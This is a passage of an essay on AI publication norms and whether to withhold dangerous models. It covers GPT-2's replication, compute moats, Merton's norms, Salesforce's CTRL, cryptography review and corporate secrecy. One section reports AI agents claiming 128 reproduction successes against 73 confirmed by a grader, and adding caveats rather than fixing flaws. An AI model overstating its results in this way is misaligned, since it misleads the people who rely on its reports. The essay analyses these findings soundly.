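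Each price also covers a single successful run. The Brown students used about $500,000 worth of computing because they trained ten models with slightly different methods (the first was the best). Google gave them the computing for free, as it had given Leahy about $43,000 worth. Gokaslan told Shevlane that the company wanted to show its chips were good for training large models. He also said that Google's team asked them to release the model quietly because it did not want press stories about "Google giving out lots of dangerous compute". He thought a patient person could have done the job for under $10,000.

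Critics can fairly say that a five-figure price did not stop people from rebuilding GPT-2 in 2019. The $48 run is weaker evidence because that price was not available then. Karpathy estimates that the price has fallen by a factor of about 2.5 a year on average. At that rate, the cost would only halve during the nine months of OpenAI's staged release. Falling prices make it hopeless to keep a model of fixed ability scarce for a decade, but they matter much less if the goal is a six-month delay.

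### Copying by AI agents

Skilled work is the scarcest ingredient in rebuilding a result, but it may soon be less scarce because AI agents can now do some of it. An agent here is a language model that can write programs, run them and respond to the results. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents could rebuild the experiments in 20 ICML papers without looking at the original code. The researchers worked with the papers' authors to divide the task into 8,316 small requirements, such as training a particular model with particular settings. The best agent earned an average of 21.0% of the available credit. On three of the papers, OpenAI's o1 model earned 26.6%, while doctoral students in machine learning earned 41.4% after 48 hours of work, counting the best of three attempts.

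*RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents could reproduce one important result from each of 100 NeurIPS 2025 papers. Each of four agents got one attempt per paper, using whatever the authors had released. When that included code, data and weights, the best agent reproduced the result for 41% of papers. When the weights were missing, the figure was 27%. When there was no code and the agents had to write it from the paper, the best agent succeeded 15% of the time, and all four together succeeded in 13 of 132 attempts.

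These numbers suggest that withholding code is still a real obstacle to rebuilding results. The comparison isn't perfect, because papers released with code may be easier to reproduce for other reasons. The agents were also not the strongest available, because Salunkhe and colleagues left out the Claude, GPT and Gemini models due to their cost. The best agents in 2026 may well do better.

The failures also look fixable. On average, the agents that failed had used only 29% of their allotted computing time, and the most common mistake was writing the method without checking any of it against the paper's numbers. An attempt cost about $12, so a determined person could make many, but they would still need to know which one had worked, and the agents' own reports are unreliable. The agents claimed success 128 times, while the study's grader confirmed 73 successes. These false claims would be less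 of a problem for a scammer than for a scientist, since anyone can hear whether a cloned voice is convincing.

In a different test, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), agents were given the central questions of two unpublished NeurIPS submissions, six days, and $3,000 for use of the AI model, plus computing for experiments. The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the researchers who wrote the submissions graded the agents' papers and firmly rejected both. The agents had drawn conclusions from tiny datasets, and when reviews pointed out a weakness, they mostly added caveats instead of changing their approach. A second model, tested on one of the questions, made nearly all the same mistakes.

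Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written what they were reading. If the result holds more widely, though, it is awkward for anyone who publishes a hazardous method. The agents lacked the judgement to find a good approach, but a published paper supplies the approach, so someone who wants to copy the method mainly has to do the engineering.

### From "someone can copy it" to "withholding is futile"

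GPT-2 shows that a small team could rebuild a leading model within months. But withholding is futile only if someone who can make a good copy will also release it, and if nothing useful can happen in the meantime.

In 2019 many of the groups that could have released a copy of OpenAI's GPT-2 chose not to. Hugging Face trained its own versions and said it would not release a bigger one until OpenAI did. The Israeli company AI21 did the same, although it thought OpenAI was overrating the danger. Nvidia trained a much larger model and published the code but not the weights, which an OpenAI employee attributed to fear of bad publicity. Shevlane thinks withholding was easier for companies than it would be for universities, because companies review papers internally and can forbid a release.

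Leahy also kept his model private. He had written in *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* that he would release it on 1 July 2019 unless someone gave him a convincing reason not to. OpenAI staff called him and described how propagandists might use it, but did not persuade him. A researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of very advanced AI, then convinced him at once. The researcher said that GPT-2 itself would probably do little harm, but that it was important to establish that researchers could take their time over a release.

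But a single group can undermine withholding by releasing its own model. The Brown students released their copy because, like Zellers, they thought defenders needed such models. Salesforce released a slightly larger model in September, arguing in part that scientists' voluntary restraint was not an adequate way to govern misuse. Shevlane calls the staged release a partial success because a malicious person had to wait roughly four to seven months to download a comparable model.

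A delay like that is worth having only if someone uses it to build defences, as telephone companies might against voice cloning. Knowing that a copy will eventually appear isn't enough to predict whether anyone will do so.

The quality of the copy also matters. The Brown model scored slightly below the full GPT-2 on most tests but above the next version down, so a propagandist could get from it nearly everything that OpenAI was withholding, which was not true of Leahy's model. But defenders of restraint should be careful with this point, because criminals rarely need the best model, and a synthetic voice that does poorly on a benchmark may still fool someone over a bad phone line.

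### The compute moat

GPT-3 is the strongest counterexample to the claim that withholding is futile. OpenAI kept its weights private and sold access through an API. Leahy, who now thought researchers needed an open copy to study the dangers of later models, worked on one with a volunteer group called EleutherAI. For GPT-2, he had mostly needed to "plug the parts together". GPT-3 was too big for one processor, so the group had to split it across many machines, which he thought took five to ten good engineers. Google could not spare enough chips. The group was close to giving up when CoreWeave, a former Bitcoin-mining company, offered to buy the hardware, and then a worldwide chip shortage delayed the deliveries. By February 2022, EleutherAI had released a model about a ninth of GPT-3's size. Facebook released an open model that matched GPT-3 in size two years after GPT-3 came out.

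Shevlane calls this protection a **compute moat**. If few groups can afford to train a kind of model, there are fewer developers who need to agree on restraint, and each can decide who uses its model and for what. He adds a less obvious point, which is that cheap adaptation strengthens this control. Developers of applications once needed their own copy of a model, because they had to retrain it for each task. GPT-3 could take on many tasks from a written instruction or a few examples, and from late 2021 customers could also retrain it on OpenAI's servers. Legitimate users therefore had less reason to demand the weights, while OpenAI could watch for misuse and cut people off. (Academics' dependence on companies for access is a separate objection.)

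The same property makes a leak or an open copy worse, because a scammer can adapt the model with a sentence as easily as an honest customer can, and nobody can cut him off once he has the weights. The moat also lasts only while everyone who can rebuild the model keeps restrictions in place. One OpenAI employee told Shevlane that GPT-3's moat was "tiny" and would last "a year, at best", which turned out to be too pessimistic. Another expected the moat to grow if training runs cost billions, because no cloud company would give away that much computing as a favour.

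A later case had the opposite result. In September 2024 OpenAI introduced o1, a model that works through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI published neither the weights nor a usable description of the training, and it hid most of the model's reasoning from users. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released the weights of its R1 model. The accompanying paper explained how DeepSeek had trained R1 and reported results comparable to o1's in mathematics and programming. OpenAI's secrecy had delayed a comparable public model by about four months. DeepSeek was a well-funded laboratory with a large stock of chips, so this doesn't show that just anyone could have caught up, but once it released the weights, others could use R1 without having to develop a comparable model themselves.

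Most academic work has no such barrier. For each of their 100 papers, Salunkhe and colleagues chose the cheapest experiment that supported the main claim, and they excluded any that needed more than 96 hours on one H100, which is less than $200 at their assumed price of $2 an hour. Selecting for low cost makes the sample unrepresentative of the whole field, but it includes plenty of ordinary university research. If the voice cloner is about as cheap to train, the price of computing will not stop people from copying it. Withholding the code, data and weights would still stop people who lack the skill to rebuild it, until someone with that skill posts a copy. To slow down skilled people, the method would have to be withheld too, and even then a capable group may work it out after learning that it can be done, as happened with o1.

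## Do the ideals of science forbid withholding results?

Some researchers would object to withholding the voice cloner even if doing so kept it from scammers for years. They think scientists owe their results to everyone. Merton's four norms are the best-known statement of that duty.

Merton first published his essay in 1942 as "Science and Technology in a Democratic Order". He wrote that science was under attack after a long period of security, so scientists had to justify it to the public again. He had Nazi Germany in mind, where the government had driven out Jewish scientists and condemned theories because of their authors' race. The norms gave scientists grounds for resisting a state that wanted to control their work. This history may help explain why some researchers hear a request for restraint as the beginning of censorship.

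### What each norm implies

The most direct argument against withholding results is that scientific findings are owned in common. *Normative Structure of Social Science* (Hillmert, 2021) quotes Merton calling them "a product of social collaboration". The voice-cloning group relied on published methods and free software, so if it keeps its own result private, it benefits from shared work without giving anything back. Merton's example of this fault was Henry Cavendish, an eighteenth-century scientist who left many of his discoveries unpublished. Merton allowed that Cavendish may have been modest, but thought modesty was out of place when colleagues could have used the work.

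But Cavendish had no reason to think his discoveries would hurt anyone. The norm tells scientists not to treat findings as private property, and a group that withholds a model without profiting from it isn't treating it as property in the usual sense. A community can also own something in common and agree not to hand out copies. The argument works better against a laboratory that withholds a model and sells access to it.

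Universalism, the norm that scientists should judge a claim without regard to who makes it, conflicts mainly with restricted access. Whoever grants access has to decide whom to trust, and it is easier to trust a famous professor than a student at an obscure university. OpenAI's six-month report on GPT-2 mentioned only four outside research groups as partners, and Shevlane found that many researchers seemed offended at having to wait along with the general public. A developer could make access fairer by publishing its conditions and applying them to everyone, though a condition such as secure computing facilities would still favour rich institutions.

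The norm of disinterestedness raises the question of who should decide whether to withhold a result. Merton relied on expert scrutiny to keep scientists honest, but a researcher who decides alone that her work is too dangerous to share asks colleagues to trust her character. She might be hiding a weak result or protecting a commercial advantage, as critics suspect companies of doing. But a researcher who releases a model gains citations and reputation, so she isn't a neutral judge of its safety either. The norm therefore supports having someone else review the decision, whether it is to release or to withhold.

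Critics of restraint draw their best argument from organised scepticism, since colleagues cannot test the claim that a model is dangerous if they cannot examine it. A doctoral student at Berkeley told Shevlane that he was sceptical of other people's advances unless he could probe, test and build on them himself. He thought that open release clarified what a model could do, but he also recognised that "it's too late" by the time the field has discovered that a model can be misused.

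His difficulty suggests a limit to the argument. Scepticism requires that competent outsiders can test a laboratory's claims, but it doesn't require that everyone can download the model. It also applies to claims of safety, so a researcher who demands proof that a voice cloner is dangerous should want some evidence before accepting that it is harmless.

### Why an ethos is not a proof

Merton described what scientists believe, which doesn't show that they are right. *Merton's norms and the Scientific Ethos*, a guide from BITSS, a research transparency group at Berkeley, explains that science had no formal code, so Merton inferred its norms from scientists' common practices and attitudes. He thought scientists regarded the norms as morally right as well as useful. Gobatie (1985), in *Merton's normative structure and the contemporary scientific enterprise*, objects that Merton used "norm" ambiguously,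 both for what scientists do and for what they ought to do. The ambiguity matters here because scientists may generally share their findings, and disapprove of those who don't, without being obliged to share a finding that will hurt people.

Someone who favours openness can argue, without relying on Merton's authority, that scientists should share their results because sharing produces reliable knowledge, which does a great deal of good. This is a good argument for making openness the default. But because it rests on the good that sharing does, it cannot rule out exceptions where sharing would do more harm than good.

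Merton later added a footnote saying that the bombing of Hiroshima had made many more scientists aware of the social consequences of their work. He left the four norms unchanged, and none of them covers what a scientist should do with that awareness.

### The counter-norms

Other researchers questioned whether scientists follow Merton's norms at all. Ian Mitroff, who studied business and the philosophy of science, spent three and a half years following 42 prestigious scientists who worked on the moon rocks from the Apollo missions. According to the American Institute of Physics' *Ian I. Mitroff interviews with lunar scientists* (2008), he conducted 271 interviews, from just after Apollo 11 through Apollo 16.

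In *Norms and Counter-Norms in a Select Group of the Apollo Moon Scientists* (1974), Mitroff argued that science also has a set of opposing norms. Universalism reflects the impersonal side of science, but scientists also judge a claim partly by what they know of the person making it. The counter-norm to common ownership is secrecy, which scientists use to keep others from taking credit for their findings. Mitroff thought each norm needed its opposite to restrain it, so he did not regard secrecy as mere misconduct. He thought science would probably collapse if scientists followed any one norm without limit. A scientist who had to publish every half-finished result, for example, would spread many mistakes.

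Mitroff's scientists were a small elite working on an unusual project. *Normative Dissonance in Science* (Anderson, Martinson and De Vries, 2007) later surveyed a much larger group of American scientists on similar questions. Most endorsed Merton's norms, but fewer said they lived up to them, and they thought their colleagues mostly followed the counter-norms. People tend to judge themselves more kindly than others, so colleagues may behave better than the answers suggest. Even so, the survey shows that scientists can sincerely hold an ideal of openness while working in a profession they believe often ignores it.

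This evidence undermines the claim that someone who withholds a result has stopped doing science. If a field lets a researcher keep a finding to herself for months to protect her claim to it, it cannot reasonably forbid her from ever doing so to protect people from fraud. But ordinary secrecy benefits the researcher and usually ends when she publishes, so it is a poor model for hazard norms. Critics can also reply that science already has too much secrecy, and that fear of misuse would give researchers a respectable excuse for more. Outsiders would often be unable to tell whether a researcher was trying to prevent misuse or protect her own claim.

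### Are scientists exempt from ordinary responsibility?

In *Science, Policy, and the Value-Free Ideal* (2009), the philosopher Heather Douglas argues that everyone has a general duty to avoid recklessness (knowingly taking an unreasonable risk) and negligence (failing to notice a risk that a reasonable person would have seen). Some people also have duties that come with a role, such as a doctor's duty to patients. Douglas writes that these role responsibilities come "over and above the general responsibilities we all share" (quoted in Kou, Calacci and Lin, *Dead Zone of Accountability*, 2025). So a scientist's duty to share findings does not cancel the general duty to avoid foreseeable harm.

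Douglas argues that scientists could hand that general duty to someone else, but they would lose much of their freedom, because whoever took it over would need enough power over research to carry it out. Researchers who want to keep that freedom therefore have a reason to consider the consequences themselves.

One reply is that knowledge is so valuable that society should excuse scientists from worrying about its uses. Soon after the Second World War, the physicist Percy Bridgman argued that making scientists responsible for every use of their discoveries would stop them from doing the work society wanted from them, and that society should deal with the uses itself. This argument is most persuasive where society has institutions that can do so. As Kou and colleagues point out, medical knowledge often goes through long vetting before it affects anyone, whereas machine learning research can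 quickly reach real applications.

Another reply is that researchers cannot foresee how people will use their work. This is often true of general methods. Someone who finds a slightly better way to adjust a model's weights could hardly list its possible uses, and on Douglas's view she would not be negligent if a criminal later benefited. But anyone who builds a voice cloner can foresee that scammers will want it.

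Kou and colleagues are mainly concerned with papers that promise social benefits without supporting evidence. They say the field escapes criticism for such promises partly because people believe they lie outside a machine learning scientist's role. Their argument is also relevant to misuse. If the voice-cloning paper begins by promising to help patients who have lost their speech, its authors have claimed to know something about how people will use the method, so they can't then say that its harmful uses are beyond their competence.

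### What researchers told Shevlane

Shevlane interviewed 42 members of the field between 2019 and 2021, and several defended openness with arguments that go beyond Merton's. The interviewees were not a random sample, and Shevlane doesn't say how many held each view, so the interviews are more useful for understanding how researchers reason than for estimating how common each view is.

Some believed that science produces knowledge and that knowledge is good for the world. Shevlane asked the most senior researcher at a large industry laboratory what they would do with a model they expected to be harmful overall. The researcher could not think of such a case, and said that even Albert Einstein and Richard Feynman thought nuclear physics had done more good than harm. Shevlane doubts that they thought so. Feynman became depressed after the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and Einstein said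 the "one great mistake" of his life was signing a letter that urged the United States to build nuclear weapons.

A Google researcher suggested that investment in AI might even weaken authoritarian governments, because it would educate their people. Knowledge of a government's crimes may well threaten it, but the government can use face recognition to help find the people who know about them. When Shevlane asked researchers how much of AI research might be even remotely relevant to surveillance, one said probably all of it and another said over half.

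Others thought that society, not science, determines what a technology does. A professor who also worked for a large technology company said people could use GPT-2 to cause harm, but they could also stab someone in the eye with a pen. Shevlane asked whether a bomb was better suited to harm than a pen. The professor said no, because a pen's effects depend on social conditions such as literacy. Social conditions do matter, but the professor ignored that some tools make it much easier to hurt people, and societies regulate explosives more strictly than pens for that reason.

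A more moderate version of this view is more convincing. One American researcher said that policymakers should stop the misuse itself, because researchers have no power over users. A doctoral student added that researchers are not experts in economics or regulation, and should explain the risks to people who are. This division of labour is sensible, but it gives researchers a reason to warn the authorities before a release, early enough for them to act. The student at a Canadian laboratory who expected his own work to be "pretty harmful" defended it differently, saying that someone else would do it if he didn't. Another student rejected the idea that society decides how to use its tools. He thought that economic forces and incentives shape what happens, and that nobody controls them.

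A third group worried that alarm would damage the field. If researchers exaggerate what their systems can do, the public may stop believing them, and disappointed funders may withdraw, as they did in earlier "AI winters". One researcher complained that talk of surveillance would make it hard to raise money for lip-reading software to help people with impaired speech. A doctoral student at Cambridge told Shevlane that researchers have two conversations about the risks and future of AI, one quietly among themselves and another in public.

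False alarms do cause harm, and researchers are right to correct them. But this concern is hard to reconcile with the ideal of openness. Someone who believes the public is entitled to a model's weights has little basis for objecting to the public hearing why some of its builders are afraid of it.

### Salesforce's argument for releasing CTRL

The software company Salesforce used several of these arguments to defend CTRL, a language model it released in September 2019, before OpenAI had released the full GPT-2. CTRL was easier to steer than GPT-2 because users could begin with a "control code" that specified a subject or style. Given an invented CNN web address with a 2007 date and some words about a US president meeting the British prime minister, it wrote a news story about George W. Bush and Tony Blair. With a 2014 date, it wrote about Barack Obama and David Cameron. Some researchers had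 dismissed the danger of GPT-2 because it was hard to control, but that argument applied less to CTRL.

*CTRL* (2019) says that openness and replicability are central to "the scientific ethos" and that, prima facie, they favour releasing complete results. Salesforce was therefore treating openness as a default that a stronger reason could outweigh, and it described the precautions it took before releasing the model. Its researchers imagined how people might misuse the model and consulted the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include companies and campaign groups. They also published a code of conduct, which they admitted had no legal force, and asked users to email them about what they were doing with CTRL.

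Three Salesforce researchers, Varshney, Keskar and Socher, gave a fuller defence in a companion paper, *Pretrained AI Models* (2019). They argue that machine learning researchers are particularly bad at restraining themselves. Leaderboards give the whole field the same specific, difficult goals and show everyone how they compare with their rivals. Psychologists have found that such goals motivate people strongly but can make them neglect everything else. The paper cites two historians of science, David Kaiser and Jonathan Moreno, who asked whether anyone could set aside their excitement about their own work and judge its risks objectively.

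They also argue that the developer is the wrong person to focus on, because users decide what a technology becomes. Ford built the Model T as a passenger car, but farmers used its engine to run washing machines and butter churns. Adapting a language model is even easier. A user can keep the early layers, which have learned general features, and retrain only the last few on new data. Varshney and colleagues estimated that training one leading model had cost $60,000, while adapting a similar one to answer questions cost $3.

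Both of these points are plausible, but neither is a good reason to release a model. If researchers are too caught up in their work to recognise its dangers, they are also poor judges of whether it is safe to release. Kaiser and Moreno's title, "Self-censorship is not enough", suggests adding outside oversight to researchers' own restraint. Shevlane writes that the Salesforce argument is arguably circular, because it uses researchers' supposed inability to restrain themselves to justify a lack of restraint. The cost figures can also support withholding a model. An OpenAI employee told Shevlane that because training is so much more expensive than adaptation, a developer that uploads its weights gives up its only chance to influence how people use them.

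The outside review was also weaker than *CTRL* suggests. The paper describes it as an alternative to self-governance, drawing on "a broad set of values from across society". Shevlane learned from someone at the Partnership on AI that Salesforce had consulted only the Partnership's staff, not its member organisations. The staff gave Salesforce a list of questions, such as why it might regret the release a year later, but did not recommend releasing the model. Salesforce answered the questions privately and sent back a summary of its conclusions. It refused to show Shevlane the answers, and had asked the staff to sign confidentiality agreements. Reviewers who see only a summary and cannot stop a release may improve a developer's thinking, but they don't give society a say in the decision.

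### Are weights knowledge or machinery?

Salesforce said that releasing CTRL would "foster transparency". Shevlane asks what the release made transparent, since a file of weights reveals almost nothing about how the company makes decisions. The file does let other people run the model. The disagreement depends partly on whether weights are a kind of knowledge, which scientists expect one another to share, or a kind of machine, which someone can build and study without giving it away.

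People can build a model without understanding it, though researchers who think of weights as knowledge often quote Feynman's remark, "What I cannot create, I do not understand." These researchers build models to learn about intelligence, and other scientists may need the model itself to check their findings. But nobody wrote the weights by hand, and researchers generally admit that they have little idea how the numbers produce a model's behaviour. Of 1,449 papers submitted to the ICLR conference in 2019, only about ten were about interpreting models. A scammer can also clone a voice without learning how the model does it.

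Shevlane concludes that a model is both information and a tool. People can copy the file like any other information, and with the right computer they can use it to perform tasks. He thinks the scientific setting gives models a sort of "diplomatic immunity", so that researchers treat them as scientific objects and overlook that they are also hazardous machines.

The distinction affects how a developer can limit misuse. Someone with a set of medical records can publish the averages and keep the names private, because the harmless information is separate from the sensitive information. A voice cloner has no separate part that works only for scammers. Microsoft ran into this problem when it released DialoGPT, a chatbot that sometimes produced offensive replies, without the small piece of code needed to generate text. Other people wrote replacements, and one of DialoGPT's creators linked to them.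 Anyone who used a replacement had the complete chatbot, including its offensive replies. A developer that hosts a model treats it as a tool and can refuse particular uses or cut off a user who breaks the rules.

Model weights can still have scientific value. A researcher who wants to know why a model treats some accents worse than others may need to look inside it, which a hosted service usually won't allow. But scientists in other fields restrict access to objects they need for research. Whittlestone and Ovadya mention that specialist organisations classify microorganisms by risk, and laboratories handle them accordingly. A biologist can publish a finding about a dangerous virus without sending samples to every reader. Researchers who regard weights as scientific specimens can accept similar rules for the most dangerous models.

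Merton applied his argument to technology as well as ideas, so his essay does not settle the question in favour of restraint. He thought that common ownership clashed with treating technology as private property, and he criticised patents that let their owners keep an invention out of use. That criticism could extend to a company that keeps its model weights private and charges for access.

The distinction also doesn't help when the method itself is dangerous. OpenAI controlled access to GPT-3, but competitors could learn from its papers that making models larger would make them more capable. Connor Leahy, who by then was trying to build an open copy, told Shevlane that nearly all the damage was done when the GPT-3 paper came out. OpenAI had delayed the paper by some months. An employee told Shevlane that the laboratory tried to weigh the likely effects of such papers, but the arguments were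 abstract and hard to settle. Code falls between a method and a machine, because a person can read it as an explanation and a computer can run it. If the voice-cloning group wants to keep its method secret as well as its weights, it cannot avoid the conflict with Merton's norms by saying it is withholding only a machine.

### The cryptographers and the National Security Agency

Academic cryptographers faced this harder kind of conflict in the late 1970s. Until then, governments had done most of the work in cryptography, the study of secret codes. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published the idea of public-key cryptography, which lets people communicate secretly without first meeting to exchange a key. Each person publishes one key, which anyone can use to lock a message, and keeps a second key private to unlock it. The US National Security Agency (NSA),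 which intercepts foreign communications, feared that published research would help other countries protect theirs.

In July 1977 an NSA employee, writing as a private citizen, warned a professional society of engineers that publishing work on cryptography might break arms export laws. Hellman took legal advice and still presented his group's work at a conference that autumn. The next year the government put a secrecy order on an invention by George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, but withdrew it after protests.

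The NSA's director, Bobby Inman, then sought an agreement with the universities. The American Council on Education brought together academics and an NSA representative, and in 1981 the group recommended a trial of voluntary review. Authors would send their cryptography papers to the NSA before publication. The agency could ask for changes or a delay, and an advisory committee would consider disputes, but authors and journals would remain free to publish. Davida, the only member to dissent, thought the NSA had not shown that open research did harm. He also thought that restricting it would weaken the protection of civilian data.

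Some researchers submitted papers for pre-publication review, and academic cryptography continued to grow. This shows that scientists who care about openness can accept such review without destroying their field. There is much less evidence here that review prevents harm, because outsiders could not tell which papers would have damaged American intelligence.

In 1982, a National Academy of Sciences panel considered the wider problem. The sociologist Thomas Gieryn, whom Shevlane quotes, noted that its report separated scientific knowledge from "know-how" or "recipes" that someone could use directly to make hardware. Public-key cryptography already made that distinction difficult, because a paper could prove that a code worked and tell readers how to build it. The panel recommended leaving most university research open and allowing limited restrictions only where a field was moving quickly,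 the work had direct military uses, an adversary would soon gain from it, and that adversary could not easily get it elsewhere. The last condition would matter most for the voice cloner, because other groups might soon build one themselves.

The NSA also had advantages that nobody has in machine learning. It was a single agency with long experience of the danger, whereas knowledge of AI misuse is scattered among companies, police forces, banks and academics. There were few academic cryptographers, and they published mostly through journals and conferences that took months, so the agency could read a paper during review. Now the voice-cloning group could post its preprint before any reviewer had replied.

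The potential harm from publishing cryptography was also different. Strong codes mainly protect people, and the NSA stood to lose its ability to read their messages. A voice cloner gives a scammer a new ability without giving his victims any protection, so the success of open cryptography is a weak argument for releasing it. But the history is also a reason to be wary of leaving such decisions to experts working in secret. British government cryptographers discovered public-key cryptography several years before Diffie and Hellman and kept it secret until 1997, by which time the published version was protecting payments on the internet.

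## Does restraint let large laboratories control knowledge and avoid scrutiny?

When a company decides that a model is too dangerous to release, it also keeps the model from its competitors and critics. Many academics therefore suspect that hazard norms would benefit large laboratories more than the public. They claim that companies use safety as an excuse for commercial secrecy, that restraint leaves universities further behind, and that outsiders cannot check a closed model. Each claim needs its own evidence, because a company could be sincere about safety and still leave universities behind.

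### Safety as an excuse

In *Artificial Intelligence Research Needs Responsible Publication Norms*, the legal scholar Crootof (2019) wanted researchers to weigh harm before publishing, but warned that a laboratory might exaggerate a danger to justify secrecy that suited it anyway. She called this "the pretext problem". She argued that a laboratory can withhold a model and still disclose what the model can do and why it is being withheld. Outsiders can then compare the danger with the commercial benefit, and publicly criticise reasons that "don't pass the laugh test".

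This works only if the company explains which reason applies to each detail it withholds. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) cites "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications" for leaving out the model's size and structure, the hardware, the amount of computation, the data and the training method. It gives both reasons for the whole list, so a reader can't tell which details OpenAI thought were dangerous. Some are hard to connect with misuse. For example, knowing which chips OpenAI used wouldn't help a propagandist.

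Disclosure might help a rival laboratory, and a defender of OpenAI could say that this is dangerous too, because laboratories in a close race may neglect safety. But if the feared harm is that competitors will catch up, the company would keep the same secrets whether it was motivated by caution or self-interest, so outsiders cannot tell which is its motive.

OpenAI published a long account of GPT-4's risks alongside the report and said it was committed to independent auditing. It also planned to share more technical details with third parties, who would advise it on weighing competition and safety against the scientific value of openness. That plan was close to what Crootof had asked for, but OpenAI set no date for it.

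The motive was plainer at Google DeepMind. According to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025), the Financial Times reported in April 2025 that the laboratory had made it harder to publish research, citing seven current and former DeepMind scientists. An extract in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) describes a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Researchers often had to persuade several staff members that a paper was worth publishing. One researcher could not imagine DeepMind releasing "the transformer papers" now. Google researchers published the transformer design in 2017, and OpenAI built its GPT models on it.

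*Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025), another summary of the same report, says the purpose was to keep a competitive edge. According to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, the scientists also said that DeepMind had held back work showing its own models performing poorly and work exposing weaknesses in OpenAI's. A laboratory could have a safety reason to delay a paper about a rival's weakness, since the rival could fix it first, but a safety reason for hiding its own disappointing results is much harder to think of. All these accounts depend on one newspaper's unnamed sources, but the newspaper had several sources, and they described specific rules.

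That same month, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was available to the public without a model card, the document that describes a model and its safety tests. This was the reverse of what a hazard norm would require. A Google spokesperson said on 2 April that the card was "forthcoming", but Fortune (2025) reported a week later that Google had still not published it. OpenAI had also released its Deep Research tool weeks before publishing the safety document for it.

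These cases show that companies withhold a great deal for commercial reasons and that some barely hide it. They don't show that companies usually invent dangers, because a company that can openly cite competition has little need for a pretext. They also suggest that rejecting hazard norms would not get DeepMind's withheld papers published.

In February 2019, soon after OpenAI announced GPT-2, the digital rights group EFF argued that companies always have reasons to keep code and data private, and that a research culture of publishing is one thing that counters them. If a respected laboratory can withhold a model without losing its standing, others may decide that they can too. On this view, a sincere laboratory could weaken the norm of publishing as much as a cynical one. DeepMind's later restrictions fit this prediction, but the reports attribute them to investors' fear that Google had lost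 its lead to OpenAI and do not link them to GPT-2.

EFF also objected when OpenAI compared its decision to "responsible disclosure" in computer security. Security researchers withhold details of a flaw until the software's maker can fix it, but OpenAI had no maker to warn and, at that point, no date for releasing the model. This objection suggests that caution can be told from ordinary secrecy by asking what the delay is for and when it will end. The staged release of GPT-2 did better by that standard than EFF had expected. DeepMind's six-month embargo has an end date, but nobody needs that time to prepare a defence.

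Another test is whether a company withholds only what its stated fear justifies. Suppose a company builds the voice cloner and says it fears scammers. That is a reason to keep the weights, and perhaps the method, private, but not to hide how often the model fails for people with certain accents, how much electricity it uses, or whether the company has already caught customers committing fraud with it.

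### The gap between companies and universities

Companies dominated the field's most expensive research well before GPT-4. Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson measured companies' growing dominance in a 2023 paper in *Science*, which MIT Sloan summarises. Thompson said people might worry about academics being priced out, and that "our research is saying that's in fact happening."

| Measure | Earlier | Later |
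|---|---|---|
| New AI doctorates from North American universities who joined companies | 21% (2004) | Almost 70% (2020) |
| Papers at leading AI conferences with a company author | 22% (2000) | 38% (2020) |
| Largest AI models that came from companies | 11% (2010) | 96% (2021) |
| Benchmarks led by a company, alone or with a university | 62% (before 2017) | 91% (since 2020) |

Company authors appeared on well under half of the papers, so universities were still producing most of the literature, but they had lost the lead in building the largest models and in winning benchmarks. Money explains much of that loss. In 2021, non-defence US government agencies allocated $1.5 billion to AI, about as much as Google's parent company had spent on DeepMind alone in 2019. Companies worldwide spent more than $340 billion on AI in 2021. A later Brookings analysis adds that companies have better access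 to data and skilled people.

The newest figures are more lopsided. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts 95 notable models from 2025, of which companies produced 87, universities produced one, and companies and universities together produced five. The count comes from Epoch AI, which selects models by hand for reasons such as setting a record or attracting many citations. This selection can leave out a small university model that is scientifically valuable, but the count does show that companies build most of the models that get the most attention.

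The gap in computing power is also growing. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the leading company-owned supercomputers became 2.7 times more powerful each year between 2019 and March 2025, while those owned by governments and universities became 1.9 times more powerful. At those rates, the ratio doubles about every two years. The largest known public machine, El Capitan at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, had 22% of the performance of the largest known company machine, xAI's Colossus. A university group would get only a small share of a public machine's time.

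Universities would have fallen behind in computing power even if every company had published everything, but restraint can make this gap matter more. A group that could never afford to train a very large model can still download one and study how it works, unless the developer withholds the weights. Crootof accepted that closed publication systematically favours large institutions, but thought OpenAI had reduced the problem by sharing GPT-2 with partners. EFF wanted OpenAI to go further and offer the full model to academics.

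Released weights would not let a university train the next model, though. Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson wanted enough public capacity to audit companies' models and build alternatives that serve the public, but did not ask that universities produce a fixed share of AI research. They supported public datasets, funding to keep researchers in universities, and shared computing centres. These measures would help academics without requiring anyone to release a hazardous model, but they are hard to provide on the scale required. On Canada's national research computing system, academics' demand for graphics processors grew 25-fold from 2013, and supply met only about 20% of it in the years before the paper.

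### When openness also favours large firms

David Gray Widder, Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker dispute the assumption that open releases take power away from large companies. They argue that releasing a model does not share the most important resources. Users still need computing power, which a few companies sell, and cannot repeat the training without the data and paid labour that went into it. The company that released the model benefits because outsiders, often unpaid, find its faults and build tools that suit it, and the company can put their improvements into its own products. Most researchers, for example, learned to use Facebook's PyTorch or Google's TensorFlow. A company can also describe itself as open when it lobbies against regulation.

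Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives some support to this criticism, although Mozilla campaigns for open software. The report examined sixteen notable models that their developers call open or that people can download. None came with the description of training data that the usual definition of open-source AI requires, so users can run and adapt these models but can't see how to make one.

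However, Mozilla also reports that the best open model was only three points behind the best closed one on a common index of ability, at 60% of the price. A customer who can switch to such a model depends less on the leading laboratories, even if another large company made it. In Switzerland, a public consortium trained a national model on public supercomputers and released the weights, data and training code. Widder, West and Whittaker are right that publishing weights doesn't redistribute the means of making them, but openness can do more when the public also pays for the computing, as it did in Switzerland.

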